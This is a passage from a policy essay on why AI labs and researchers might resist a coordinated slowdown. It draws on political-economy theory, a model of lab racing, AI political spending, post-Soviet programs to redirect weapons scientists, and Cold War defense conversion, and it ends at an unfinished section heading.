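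Capabilities researchers are in much the same position as the 60 uncertain voters. Some would do well at safety work and might come to prefer it, while others would find that their skills no longer counted for much, and they can't be sure in advance which group they would be in. They aren't a majority of voters, but Fernandez and Rodrik note that the argument also applies when an interest group makes the decision. Short trials could reduce the uncertainty. The roughly 100 technical employees whom Anthropic moved to safety projects in November will soon have a better idea of how they would fare in a slowdown.

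A reform can also fail because people expect it to be temporary. Few researchers will spend a year learning a new field if they think the race will resume the year after. But a reform that lasts long enough can create its own supporters. A 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, points out that people move into the work that a reform rewards and then vote to keep it. A pacing law could gain supporters in the same way, among people whose safety and auditing jobs depend on it.

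Fernandez and Rodrik see this pattern in the trade reforms of Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments opened these economies against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the new policies. The cases fit the theory, but they offer little guidance on how a democracy could start such a reform.

### When the losers fear for their power

Powerful groups may resist change mainly because they fear losing power, rather than income. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, observe that the Luddites, the English weavers who fought the new machines, lost their livelihoods but couldn't stop mechanization. A group strong enough to stop a change would usually do better to allow it and tax the proceeds, but it can do that only if it stays in power.

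In their model, a monopolist who controls the government decides whether to block a rival with better technology. As an invented example, suppose holding power is worth 10 to the monopolist, the old business earns 4, and a tax on the rival would bring in 6. Blocking the rival costs 1 and leaves the monopolist with a 90% chance of staying in power.

- If the monopolist blocks the rival, the expected result is 0.9 × 10 + 4 − 1 = 12.
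- If the monopolist lets the rival in and the chance of staying in power is still 90%, the expected result is 0.9 × (10 + 6) = 14.4.
- If letting the rival in reduces that chance to 50%, the expected result is 0.5 × (10 + 6) = 8.

The monopolist loses its old business in both of the last two cases, but it has a reason to block the rival only in the last one.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this idea to explain why railways spread unevenly. In 1850, Britain had 9,797 kilometers of track and the Russian Empire had 501. Industrialization threatened landowners' incomes across Europe, but landowners in Britain and Germany let industry grow because they expected to keep their political power. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary held railways back because they feared that railways would bring revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that their explanation of the difference is speculative.

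*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) refines their earlier theory. Rulers with strong competitors accept new technology because they would lose power without it, and very secure rulers accept it because it doesn't threaten them. Rulers in between, who face little competition but still fear being replaced, are the most likely to block it. Foreign threats make blocking less likely. Russia, for example, began to industrialize in earnest after its defeat in the Crimean War showed how dangerous backwardness was.

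In principle, the new industrialists could have bought off the old rulers by promising them a share of future profits. But once the industrialists held power, nobody could have made them pay. The commitment problem is worse here than in the voting example because the old rulers would have to enforce the promise just after losing the means to do so.

The AI labs don't fit the theory neatly, because they own the new technology that the reform would restrain, but they could have a similar fear. A regulator who can forbid a training run takes over a lab's most important decision. The lab may also lose bargaining power with the government as the slowdown continues. If the state promises today to compensate the labs fully for their losses, it might be tempted to pay less in five years, when it no longer depends on their cooperation.

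Most employees and outside investors probably fear losing money most, and a payment could in principle compensate them. Founders who believe they are building the most important technology in history have more to fear from losing control over it, and a payment would do little to make up for that loss.

The labs' offers so far are consistent with a fear of losing control. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Altman has matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators access. They also point out that these evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. The labs would give up secrecy but still decide for themselves whether to stop. But a lab that cared only about revenue might make the same offer, so the offer doesn't show whether labs fear losing control more than losing revenue.

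Foreign threats pushed the tsars to accept a technology they had resisted, whereas fear of China gives American AI labs and officials a reason to resist restraint, even if they would otherwise welcome it.

### Resistance from interest and resistance from rivalry

A lab may refuse to slow down for two reasons. It may lose money or influence even if every other lab slows down too, which is resistance from interest. Or it may be willing to slow down with everyone else but afraid to go first, which is resistance from rivalry. The values below are hypothetical.

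| Source of resistance | No lab slows down | Only this lab slows down | Every lab slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Interest | 10 | 4 | 7 |

Neither lab will slow down alone, and both can honestly say that competition prevents it. Their positions differ only when someone proposes a rule that binds every lab. The first lab gains 2 from the rule and will support it if it is confident that its rivals will obey. The second loses 3 and will oppose the rule unless it receives a stake worth more than 3. If most resistance comes from rivalry, enforcing the rule matters more than compensating the labs that lose from it.

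In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much rivalry speeds up the labs. The paper models three labs during a "takeoff period," which begins when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capabilities research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

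More capabilities research helps a lab finish sooner, but leaves less time for safety research to make the models less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the final value of all three labs. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A lab that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning.

Under a common rule that slows everyone equally, one more month of delay costs the labs only time, which Gan values at 0.25% a month. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger, measured as the total hazard over the period, by at least that much. A racing lab requires a much larger reduction:

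N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly loss from waiting. The first term is three times r because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. In the second term, κ is how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The second term disappears when all labs follow a common rule, because one of them still wins the prize no matter how slowly they all go.

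A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the three labs would together. The table gives the results.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
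| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, one lab acting alone reduces the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. If it cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. The contest would also end if every lab published its findings at once, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In reality, foreign rivals would read the findings too.

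Gan assumes the 18 months in the race, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of labs, taking all three from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to. The 69 months follow from these choices and several others, and he calls the exercise illustrative.

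His conclusions about rivalry depend heavily on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it. If the chance is 25%, the contest explains 44%. If it is below about 12%, the labs don't choose the assumed speed, however strong the contest is. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10%, but these don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous.

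More importantly, the model leaves out most of the self-interested reasons for resistance. Gan defines the common rule as the speed that is best for the labs as a group, and ignores what they earn from customers along the way. He also leaves out foreign labs and any harm to people outside the industry. In the model, the computing power available to each lab keeps doubling every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over the 69 months of the common rule. But labs that slowed down would probably buy fewer chips, and their long contracts for computing power could become a burden.

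By Gan's payoff formula, the labs' combined expected value in the main case is about 3.3 times as high under the common rule as in the race. That ratio falls to about 1.2 if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, and a moderate loss of revenue or investment could then turn the labs' gain into a net loss. Lab leaders who think the danger is great therefore have a strong selfish reason to accept a common rule, while those who think it is modest may need something in return.

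### Do incumbents really oppose restraint?

The industry's campaign spending shows that some incumbents oppose some kinds of restraint. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates directly. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. An earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

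Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that favors stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it went to elections. Olson's theory explains why a few people with a great deal at stake paid for so much of this spending, but it doesn't predict that a leading lab would help fund the public's side.

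The networks fought hardest over a single seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have helped defeat Bores, but it didn't get an opponent of regulation nominated. Its spending could still deter other lawmakers from backing regulation, since they might be targeted next.

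By the general election, the industry had become more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

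Over the whole campaign, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, and Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom either network backed lost. Democrats won both houses, so many of those candidates might have lost anyway. Voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. In this case, the scattered people who stood to gain did defeat a concentrated interest, perhaps because voting takes so little effort. But people were angry mainly about data centers and jobs, and it is unclear how many would turn out to support a limit on training runs.

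Opponents of regulation can also ask for more evidence before anyone acts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how industries used this argument to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. It finds similar arguments in the AI debate, including from a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who wanted to wait until the added risks of AI were better understood. Requests for evidence can be sincere, and the paper acknowledges that independent academics make them too. But demanding evidence of harm favors incumbent labs when they hold most of that evidence.

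In public, however, people at the labs have supported pacing. Employees and executives signed "Pacing the Frontier." According to Axios, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and called it "in everyone's interest." When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right.

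The donors to Leading the Future are mostly investors and individual executives, so their donations don't necessarily show what the industry wants or that the statements are insincere. A company could also consistently oppose a patchwork of state laws and want one rule for every lab. But a general campaign for light regulation is harder to reconcile with support for a legal speed limit, and OpenAI's two most senior executives seem to be working toward different policies.

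On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. In his model, even if the accord led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

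The accord and the campaign money are weak evidence about pacing because neither involved a binding speed limit on the labs. A bill that set the same limit for all of them would be a much better test. Labs that worry only about rivals getting ahead should want it to pass, while labs that would lose from the limit itself would have reason to weaken or delay it, even if they had signed statements supporting pacing.

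## Redirecting individual scientists after the Soviet collapse

A law that slowed every AI lab would leave some highly skilled people with less money and less to do, and a country not bound by it might want to hire them. Western governments had a similar worry in 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed and its successor states could barely pay the people who had built its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They responded with programs of redirection, which means moving individuals with dangerous or sought-after skills into other work. The programs lasted long enough for researchers to survey the scientists and for auditors to check who got the money.

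### The fear that weapons scientists would sell their skills

The Soviet state had paid for almost all research. Between 1991 and 1994, state funding for science fell by 75%, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. A mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). The director of the Ioffe Institute in St. Petersburg estimated that its budget had shrunk to about a twentieth of its former size. Salaries took 25% of the institute's budget in 1991 and 65% in 1995, even though they were very low by then, and almost nothing remained for equipment.

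The weapons laboratories suffered too. In 1996 the director of Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design centers, killed himself because he could not help his employees, who had not been paid for more than five months and were "close to starvation," according to PONARS Eurasia.

In 1991 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 60,000 people in the former Soviet Union had dangerous weapons expertise, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Many of these people were now poor, and Soviet restrictions on travel had largely gone. Western officials feared that countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea would hire them. According to RFE/RL, a Carnegie report found that at least some nuclear and missile scientists wanted to work outside Russia.

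Few scientists seem to have sold what they knew. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that tens of thousands had left their laboratories to try to make money as traders and handymen in Russian cities. The nuclear designers also had little freedom to leave. Arzamas-16, the other design center, was in a remote closed city, and the government appeared to allow very little emigration from it. Perhaps few of these people would have left even without Western help, so the small number of known cases doesn't prove that the programs worked.

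### From proposal to payment

In 1991 Germany proposed an international program to support the scientists. In November 1992 the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Community agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The Russian parliament delayed the center for a year. Opponents argued that diplomatic immunity would let its staff spy and that its audits would give foreigners access to secret facilities. The center opened in March 1994 under a provisional agreement, after President Yeltsin had dissolved the parliament.

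*Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that the ISTC had committed $785 million to 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants by the end of 2007. That comes to about $11,000 per participant. A sister organization, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, supported scientists in that country.

The US Department of Energy ran its own programs. The Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994, supplemented scientists' pay in the short term and tried to create lasting private-sector jobs for them. The Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to do the same in Russia's closed nuclear cities from 1998 until 2006, when the agreement behind it expired.

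GAO's audit describes how a grant from the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention reached a scientist. When the ISTC handled the payments, it went through these steps:

1. An American national laboratory, such as Sandia or Los Alamos, drew up a project with a Russian institute and an American company, which had to match the government's contribution in cash, staff time or equipment. The laboratory listed everyone who would take part and noted whether they had direct weapons experience, indirect experience with the underlying technology, or none.
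2. An industry group judged whether the project could make money. A board of the national laboratories reviewed it, and the Department of Energy consulted other agencies before approving it.
3. Each scientist filled in a form declaring any weapons experience and choosing a code for it, such as the design of detonators. The institute's director certified the answers, and so did the ministry above the institute.
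4. The scientists did the work, sent the results to the American laboratory, and sent reports and invoices to the ISTC every quarter.
5. The money passed from the department's headquarters through two of its finance offices to the ISTC, which paid it into the scientists' personal bank accounts.

Payment was slow. One Russian institute sent a security device for nuclear containers to Sandia in October 2006 and waited more than four months for its money. Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes that GAO contacted reported delays of three months to a year. Such a delay would have been very hard on a family living on $100 a month.

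Paying people directly still had a large advantage. When an institute won an ordinary contract, it usually spent the money on months of unpaid wages, so nobody's pay rose. ISTC grants went directly to the researchers, and the institute could take only 10% for overhead. On average, a grant paid for half of a researcher's time.

The grants also gave scientists a modest stake in avoiding foreign weapons programs. The payments came in installments, and Congress barred the Department of Energy from funding anyone found to have discussed such weapons with a country of concern. A scientist who negotiated with Iran therefore risked losing her Western income. But the grants gave her no comparable stake in Russian disarmament, since she could keep her grant while spending the other half of her time designing Russian weapons.

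### What the scientists said they would do

The best-known evidence that the grants worked comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists conducted between November 2002 and January 2003. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) used it to study whether Western aid made scientists less willing to work for countries that wanted weapons of mass destruction. Overall, 21% said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who never had, including those who had applied and been refused. In her 2004 lecture, Deborah Ball concluded that "the programs work."

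The survey was careful in many respects. Interviewers from a Russian polling firm visited 20 institutes and used random samples, and only 7.4% of the scientists they contacted refused to take part. Ball and Gerber deliberately oversampled ISTC applicants, then weighted the answers to correct for it. The weighting presumably explains why the overall figure is closer to 25% than to 12%, even though half the respondents had received Western grants.

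But the sample left out the people who worried Western governments most. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey covered "open" ones, which did civilian as well as military research. Another 130 scientists in the sample had to be replaced because they were working abroad or somewhere else far away, and some of them may have been the ones willing to move. A second survey reached 600 scientists at closed biological institutes in 2004, but the institutes insisted on using their own employees as interviewers. Gerber and Ball left those answers out of their 2008 article because a scientist might not speak freely to a colleague.

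The answers are also a poor guide to how many people would actually have gone, and the 21% is better evidence of how bad conditions were. It is easy to say that one would consider a job, and a chemist who moved to Syria might have taught undergraduates rather than worked on weapons. Scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go than others. If a fifth of Russian scientists had been close to leaving for such countries, Schweitzer would probably have found more cases.

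The difference between 12% and 25% has another problem, which is that the grants didn't go to people at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of scientists with good contacts in the West would consider a job in Iran, because most of them could find something better, and that 30% of scientists without such contacts would. Suppose also that 90% of grant recipients have good contacts, compared with 25% of everyone else. The expected shares are then:

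- recipients: 0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 30% = 12%
- everyone else: 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%

These are the percentages that Ball and Gerber found, yet in this example the grants have no effect on anyone. Researchers call this selection. If the programs had instead picked the scientists most tempted to leave, the survey would understate how much the grants helped.

One survey result counts against the simplest version of this objection. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a 2005 conference paper on the same data, reports that grants from Russian sources did not make people less willing to go. If grants merely identified the most able scientists, winners of Russian grants should have been less willing too. But Western grants, unlike Russian ones, also indicate something about a person's English and foreign contacts. Applicants refused Western grants would make a better comparison group, since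 they had also sought Western money, but they made up only 12% of the sample, or about 70 people.

Respondents also knew the survey was meant to evaluate Western aid, so anyone who hoped for another grant had a good reason not to express interest in North Korea. The survey makes it plausible that the grants reduced the temptation to leave, but the true effect could be much smaller than 13 percentage points.

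The same survey covered attitudes to the new funding system, in which researchers compete for grants instead of relying on a fixed state budget. Most respondents had come to view the changes favorably, and the most positive were younger scientists and those doing well under the new system. Success may have won some scientists over, as one would expect if a reform creates its own supporters, or those who already liked competition may have applied for more grants.

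### The emergency grants

A better test would compare scientists who differed only in whether they happened to get a grant. A program funded by the financier George Soros came close to allowing that comparison. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, used the program's eligibility rule to estimate the effects of the grants. The detailed figures here come from a working paper of the same title, Ganguli (2011), which has the fullest description of the method.

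In December 1992 Soros promised $100 million for scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation wanted to help quickly, so it gave $500, about a year's salary at the time, to any basic scientist who applied and had published at least three papers in recognized journals since 1988. Applicants also had to confirm that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and meant to spend most of 1993 on their research. The payments came only four months after the announcement. More than 26,000 people received the money, and nobody checked afterwards what they did.

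Ganguli's method depends on the starting date. Two physicists in the same city might each have published two papers in 1992 and one earlier paper. Each would qualify for a grant if the earlier paper came out in 1988 but not if it came out in 1987. A few months' difference in publication date has very little to do with talent or plans, so if a physicist who just qualified does better in later years than one who just missed, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because it tests for a sudden jump in results at the cutoff.

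Many people who qualified never applied, and the records were imperfect, so crossing the cutoff raised the share of scientists with a grant by only 15 percentage points. It also raised the average number of papers published between 1994 and 1997 by about 0.4. For every 100 scientists just past the cutoff, there were 15 extra grants and about 40 extra papers. If the grants caused all of the increase, each one led to between two and three more papers. A regression with further adjustments gives a somewhat lower figure, shown in the table of Ganguli's main results.

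| Outcome | Scientists just below the cutoff | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Papers published, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Share still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +40 percentage points |

The effects are large for $500. By Ganguli's rough calculation, Soros paid about $100 for each extra paper. The exact sizes are uncertain because the jump in grants at the cutoff was small, but two checks support the general result. Ganguli found no jump among scientists with four papers instead of three, who qualified whichever side of the 1988 line they were on. When she followed individual scientists over time, those who just qualified published about 20% more each year than those who just missed out, even though most of those who qualified never received a grant.

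The money mattered most where people had few alternatives. Outside Moscow, it kept many people in science who would otherwise have left. In Moscow, where wages were higher and other jobs and funding were available, it had no detectable effect on whether people stayed in science. Among Moscow scientists who kept publishing, it seemed to reduce the likelihood of emigrating by 32 percentage points, but Ganguli found no significant effect on emigration overall.

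These results establish that a small, quick payment can keep scientists in their profession during a crisis, but not that it kept anyone from building weapons for Iran. Soros supported basic scientists rather than weapons designers, and those who emigrated generally went to the United States, Israel or Europe. The evidence on weapons scientists still comes mainly from the survey.

### Who received the money

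Soros's rule was quick to apply because anyone could check it by counting papers. The government programs had to find out who had worked on secret weapons, which was much harder. GAO's January 2008 audit of the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention found that the program often failed to do this.

The Department of Energy claimed to have helped more than 16,770 scientists. GAO obtained usable payment records for 97 projects, which had paid 6,453 people. Of these, 3,472 (54%) had declared no weapons experience, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. The department's own rules required that at least 60% of the people on each project have relevant experience from before 1991, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. One project to look for useful biological compounds had proposed a team of 27 but paid 152 people, and GAO found no sign that anyone in the department had checked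 the newcomers.

GAO also found that at least 972 of the people paid were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes said the program's money helped them hire and keep younger scientists. The program was meant to reduce the danger from existing weapons scientists, but it may have helped train new ones. Bellona (2008) reported that Congressman John Dingell said the audit raised the question of whether the program had "perversely funded a younger generation of (Russian) weapons scientists."

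The Department of Energy's program had no plan for ending. By 2007 Russia's economy had been growing for years, and officials at 14 of the institutes told GAO that they were paying salaries regularly and saw little danger of scientists leaving for countries of concern. A senior Russian atomic energy official said the program was no longer relevant. The State Department had stopped supporting institutes that could manage by themselves, but the Department of Energy was still funding 35 projects at 17 of those institutes. It had also extended its program to Iraq and Libya, partly to keep it relevant. American national laboratories received 97% of the $934,000 it had spent on Libya.

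The department's claim to have created 2,790 private jobs was also doubtful. Almost a third were part-time, and many of the numbers were unchecked company estimates. The department credited one nuclear fuel project with 510 jobs, but no more than 12 people were still working on it by the time of the audit.

### The defenders' reply

The Department of Energy disputed much of this. It said that, based on payment data for all its projects rather than GAO's selection, most participants did have weapons experience. It argued that projects sometimes needed young scientists to succeed, and that successful projects attracted the older ones. It also saw nothing wrong with part-time jobs, since even these tied former weapons scientists to civilian work.

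Some of these points are fair. GAO chose its projects by judgment rather than at random, and acknowledged that the results could not be applied to the whole program. Its 54% figure also relied on what scientists declared about themselves, and some may not have disclosed secret work. Three officials from the American laboratories said that Russian law forbade them to ask. But secrecy can't explain the 972 people who were too young, or the institutes that openly said they used the money for recruitment. GAO also doubted that the department had had time to analyze all its payment records before replying.

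The National Research Council had given a much more favorable account of the ISTC in 1996. Its committee visited 13 institutes, met about 100 scientists, and concluded that the center had achieved its main aim of giving weapons scientists other work. At Arzamas-16, grants paid about 1,200 people for around half their time. The scientists valued the foreign contacts and the recognition as well as the money. The committee's main complaint about the choice of recipients was that only 7% came from chemical or biological weapons programs, which it considered too few given the danger those programs posed.

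These two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different programs more than a decade apart. In 1996 the institutes could barely pay anyone, whereas by 2007 one Ukrainian institute had a marble foyer and a fine art collection (the department pointed out that a former employee who had become successful in the West paid for the renovation). Even in GAO's audit, many institute officials said that the money had been especially helpful in the late 1990s. Aid that was well designed for the emergency could have become wasteful ten years later. Still, the National Research Council relied heavily on conversations with people who were receiving grants or hoped to, and it had no comparison group.

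### Aid that frees money for weapons

Some members of Congress made the more basic objection that the West was helping Russia keep its weapons complex. GAO reported in 1995 that most ISTC recipients were still employed by weapons institutes and might work on weapons outside their ISTC projects. Newspapers took this to mean that American money was paying for Russian arms. The National Research Council investigated and found no evidence that ISTC funds had supported military work.

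That answer doesn't fully settle the question, because aid can support weapons work without paying for it directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute pays two researchers $100 a month each. One develops sensors for gas pipelines and the other designs warheads. The ISTC then gives the sensor researcher $300 a month, so the director stops her $100 salary and adds it to the warhead designer's pay. She still earns $200 more than before, and all the Western money goes to pipeline sensors, but the institute now spends twice as much on warhead design.

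The National Research Council noted that institute directors could reallocate a grant recipient's regular salary to keep pay roughly equal among their staff. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happened or how much of the money ended up supporting weapons work. Auditors can't find out by following only the grant money, because they would have to know what the institute would have spent without the grant.

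How much this matters depends on the program's aim. The ISTC's officials stressed that they wanted to keep weapons expertise from spreading to other countries, and had never set out to stop Russians from working on Russian weapons. A warhead designer whose salary has doubled has less reason to move to Iran, so the diverted money may even have helped keep expertise in Russia. But it was a setback for anyone who hoped that Russia's weapons complex would shrink, and the younger staff whom the institutes recruited with Western help prolonged the setback.

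The programs also depended on Russia's permission. In 2006 the deputy head of Russia's atomic energy agency said the country no longer needed American assistance. In 2010 President Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC, which later moved its headquarters from Moscow to Kazakhstan. The West therefore lost its access to the institutes, and Russia kept the scientists and whatever the aid had helped preserve.

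### How far the comparison with AI researchers holds

MIRI's draft treaty cites the ISTC as a precedent for supporting AI experts who lose their jobs. But the average holding at Anthropic, about $44 million, is nearly 4,000 times what the ISTC spent per participant. An AI program could pay much more than the ISTC did, but it would have to compete with the labs' offers, whereas Russian weapons institutes had no money to win their people back. If a foundation offered a leading researcher $5 million to leave capabilities research, a lab could offer her $10 million to stay.

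Ganguli's results for Moscow point the same way. Even modest alternatives there were enough to eliminate the grants' effect on staying in science, and AI researchers have far better alternatives than a Moscow physicist did in 1993. In her published article, Ganguli also notes that studies of science grants elsewhere had found negligible effects, and argues that funding has high returns when it is scarce. Funding for AI research is about as plentiful as it has ever been in any science.

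An AI slowdown would also require more of the people it redirects. The ISTC could count a scientist as a success if she split her time between pipeline sensors and Russian missiles, as long as she didn't go to Iran. A capabilities researcher who spent half her time on safety would still be speeding up AI with the other half. If the lab then hired someone to do the capabilities work she had given up, the program would not have slowed AI development at all.

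The problem of freed money applies to AI labs in almost the same way. If a government paid $100 million toward the salaries of a lab's safety team, and the lab would otherwise have paid them itself, the lab could spend the $100 million it saved on chips for capabilities research. Checking that the safety researchers did safety research wouldn't reveal this. To prevent it, the government would have to either pay only for work the lab would not have funded, which is hard to prove, or employ the researchers somewhere else. A binding limit on capabilities research would also help, because the lab could then do less harm with the money it saved.

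GAO's findings about recruitment also apply to AI. A program that pays former capabilities researchers well gives young people another reason to become capabilities researchers, unless it accepts only those who were in the field before a cutoff date. The Soviet programs had a natural cutoff in 1991, although they often ignored it. An AI program could set its cutoff before its own announcement. It could also check people's backgrounds more easily than the Department of Energy could, since several labs publish the names of the people who worked on each model. Staff at other labs would need some other proof.

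Timing may matter more than money. The weapons scientists never had to agree to the Soviet collapse. By the time the ISTC opened, their old jobs had lost most of their value, and the grants only had to keep them from taking dangerous new ones. AI lab employees can resist a slowdown before it starts, and the post-Soviet programs provide no evidence about how to win over people who still have that power.

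Post-Soviet conditions are a closer match for what might follow a strict halt. Suppose a treaty closed down capabilities research in most countries and AI shares lost most of their value. The labs would no longer bid for researchers, and the main worry would be that a few might go to a country that hadn't signed. Recent hires with little saved might then respond to modest, prompt grants much as scientists outside Moscow did. Researchers who had already sold shares worth millions would not need the money, and might care more about the foreign contacts and recognition that ISTC recipients valued.

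## Converting the arms industry and the weapons laboratories after the Cold War

Western grants kept many Soviet weapons scientists at work, but most of their institutes stayed in the weapons business. An AI slowdown would likewise leave whole companies with staff and equipment assembled to compete in developing more capable AI. The American arms industry lost much of its market in the decade after 1987, and many people hoped its factories and laboratories would switch to other work.

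Conversion means putting a whole organization and its equipment to a different use. A tank factory converts if it stops making tanks and uses the same people and machines to make buses. If it makes buses as well as tanks, it has only diversified, and it can shift back toward tanks when orders recover. A merger with another tank maker changes the factory's owners but not its purpose. If the factory closes, its workers and machines go to whoever will hire or buy them.

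American companies had converted quickly after the Second World War. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) explains that they mostly went back to making what they had made before the war. By the 1980s, many arms makers had little civilian business to go back to. In 1985, military orders made up 93% of American shipbuilding and repair work and two thirds of aircraft production, up from 43% of aircraft production in 1977.

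### How far the market fell

*A Just Transition?* (Powers and Markusen, 1999) reports that Congress and two presidents cut the military budget by a third in real terms after 1987 and weapons spending by nearly 70%. Private jobs that depended on defense fell from 3.5 million in 1987 to 2.1 million in 1996. The Los Angeles region lost 127,000 aerospace jobs, 45% of its total, between 1988 and 1994.

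The losses look smaller when measured from an earlier year. Korb (1996), in *Merger Mania*, pointed out that the industry was measuring its decline from the peak of the Reagan buildup. By his figures, after inflation, defense spending was 55% higher in 1985 than in 1980 and still about 8% higher in 1995. Weapons purchases were 116% above their 1980 level in 1985 and 14% below it in 1995. A company that had hired and borrowed for the peak was still in trouble, however, and AI labs with long contracts for computing power would be in a similar position.

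### What the companies did

Some contractors closed, some cut staff and waited for orders to return, and some bought their competitors. Others used their last Cold War profits to develop new products and find civilian customers, and Powers and Markusen report that these companies generally kept their sales stable and avoided layoffs. They may have had the best prospects to begin with, so their success doesn't prove that the others could have done the same.

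People disagreed about whether arms makers could compete in civilian markets. Many government officials thought they couldn't, because these companies had high overheads and were used to customers who reimbursed their costs. Kelley and Watkins argued that defense contractors might be better placed to compete than purely commercial manufacturers, since many had flexible machinery and were used to sharing information with their suppliers.

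How easily suppliers replaced lost revenue seems to have depended on what they made. *California's Shrinking Defense Contractors* (Vernez, Dardia and colleagues, 1996) studied 25 small suppliers in southern California and found that electronics and materials firms replaced it more easily than machine shops and makers of aircraft parts. Most of the 25 had shrunk, but their managers believed they could return to peak production within a few months, so the cuts in orders had reduced their output but done little to reduce their capacity.

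General Dynamics made money by leaving much of the arms business. It sold its missile, space and aircraft divisions to Hughes, Martin Marietta and Lockheed, and Korb reports that its shares rose 550% from 1991. Its chief executive and shareholders therefore did very well in a shrinking market, but the buyers kept making the weapons.

Many companies also tried to sell to foreign armies, with a great deal of government help. Powers and Markusen estimate that the US government spent $7.8 billion promoting arms exports in 1996–97, nearly half of the $16.5 billion it assigned to its whole conversion initiative over five years. The American share of the world arms market rose from about a quarter to about a half between 1985 and 1995. An AI lab that faced limits at home might also look for customers or partners in countries without those limits.

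### "Payoffs for layoffs"

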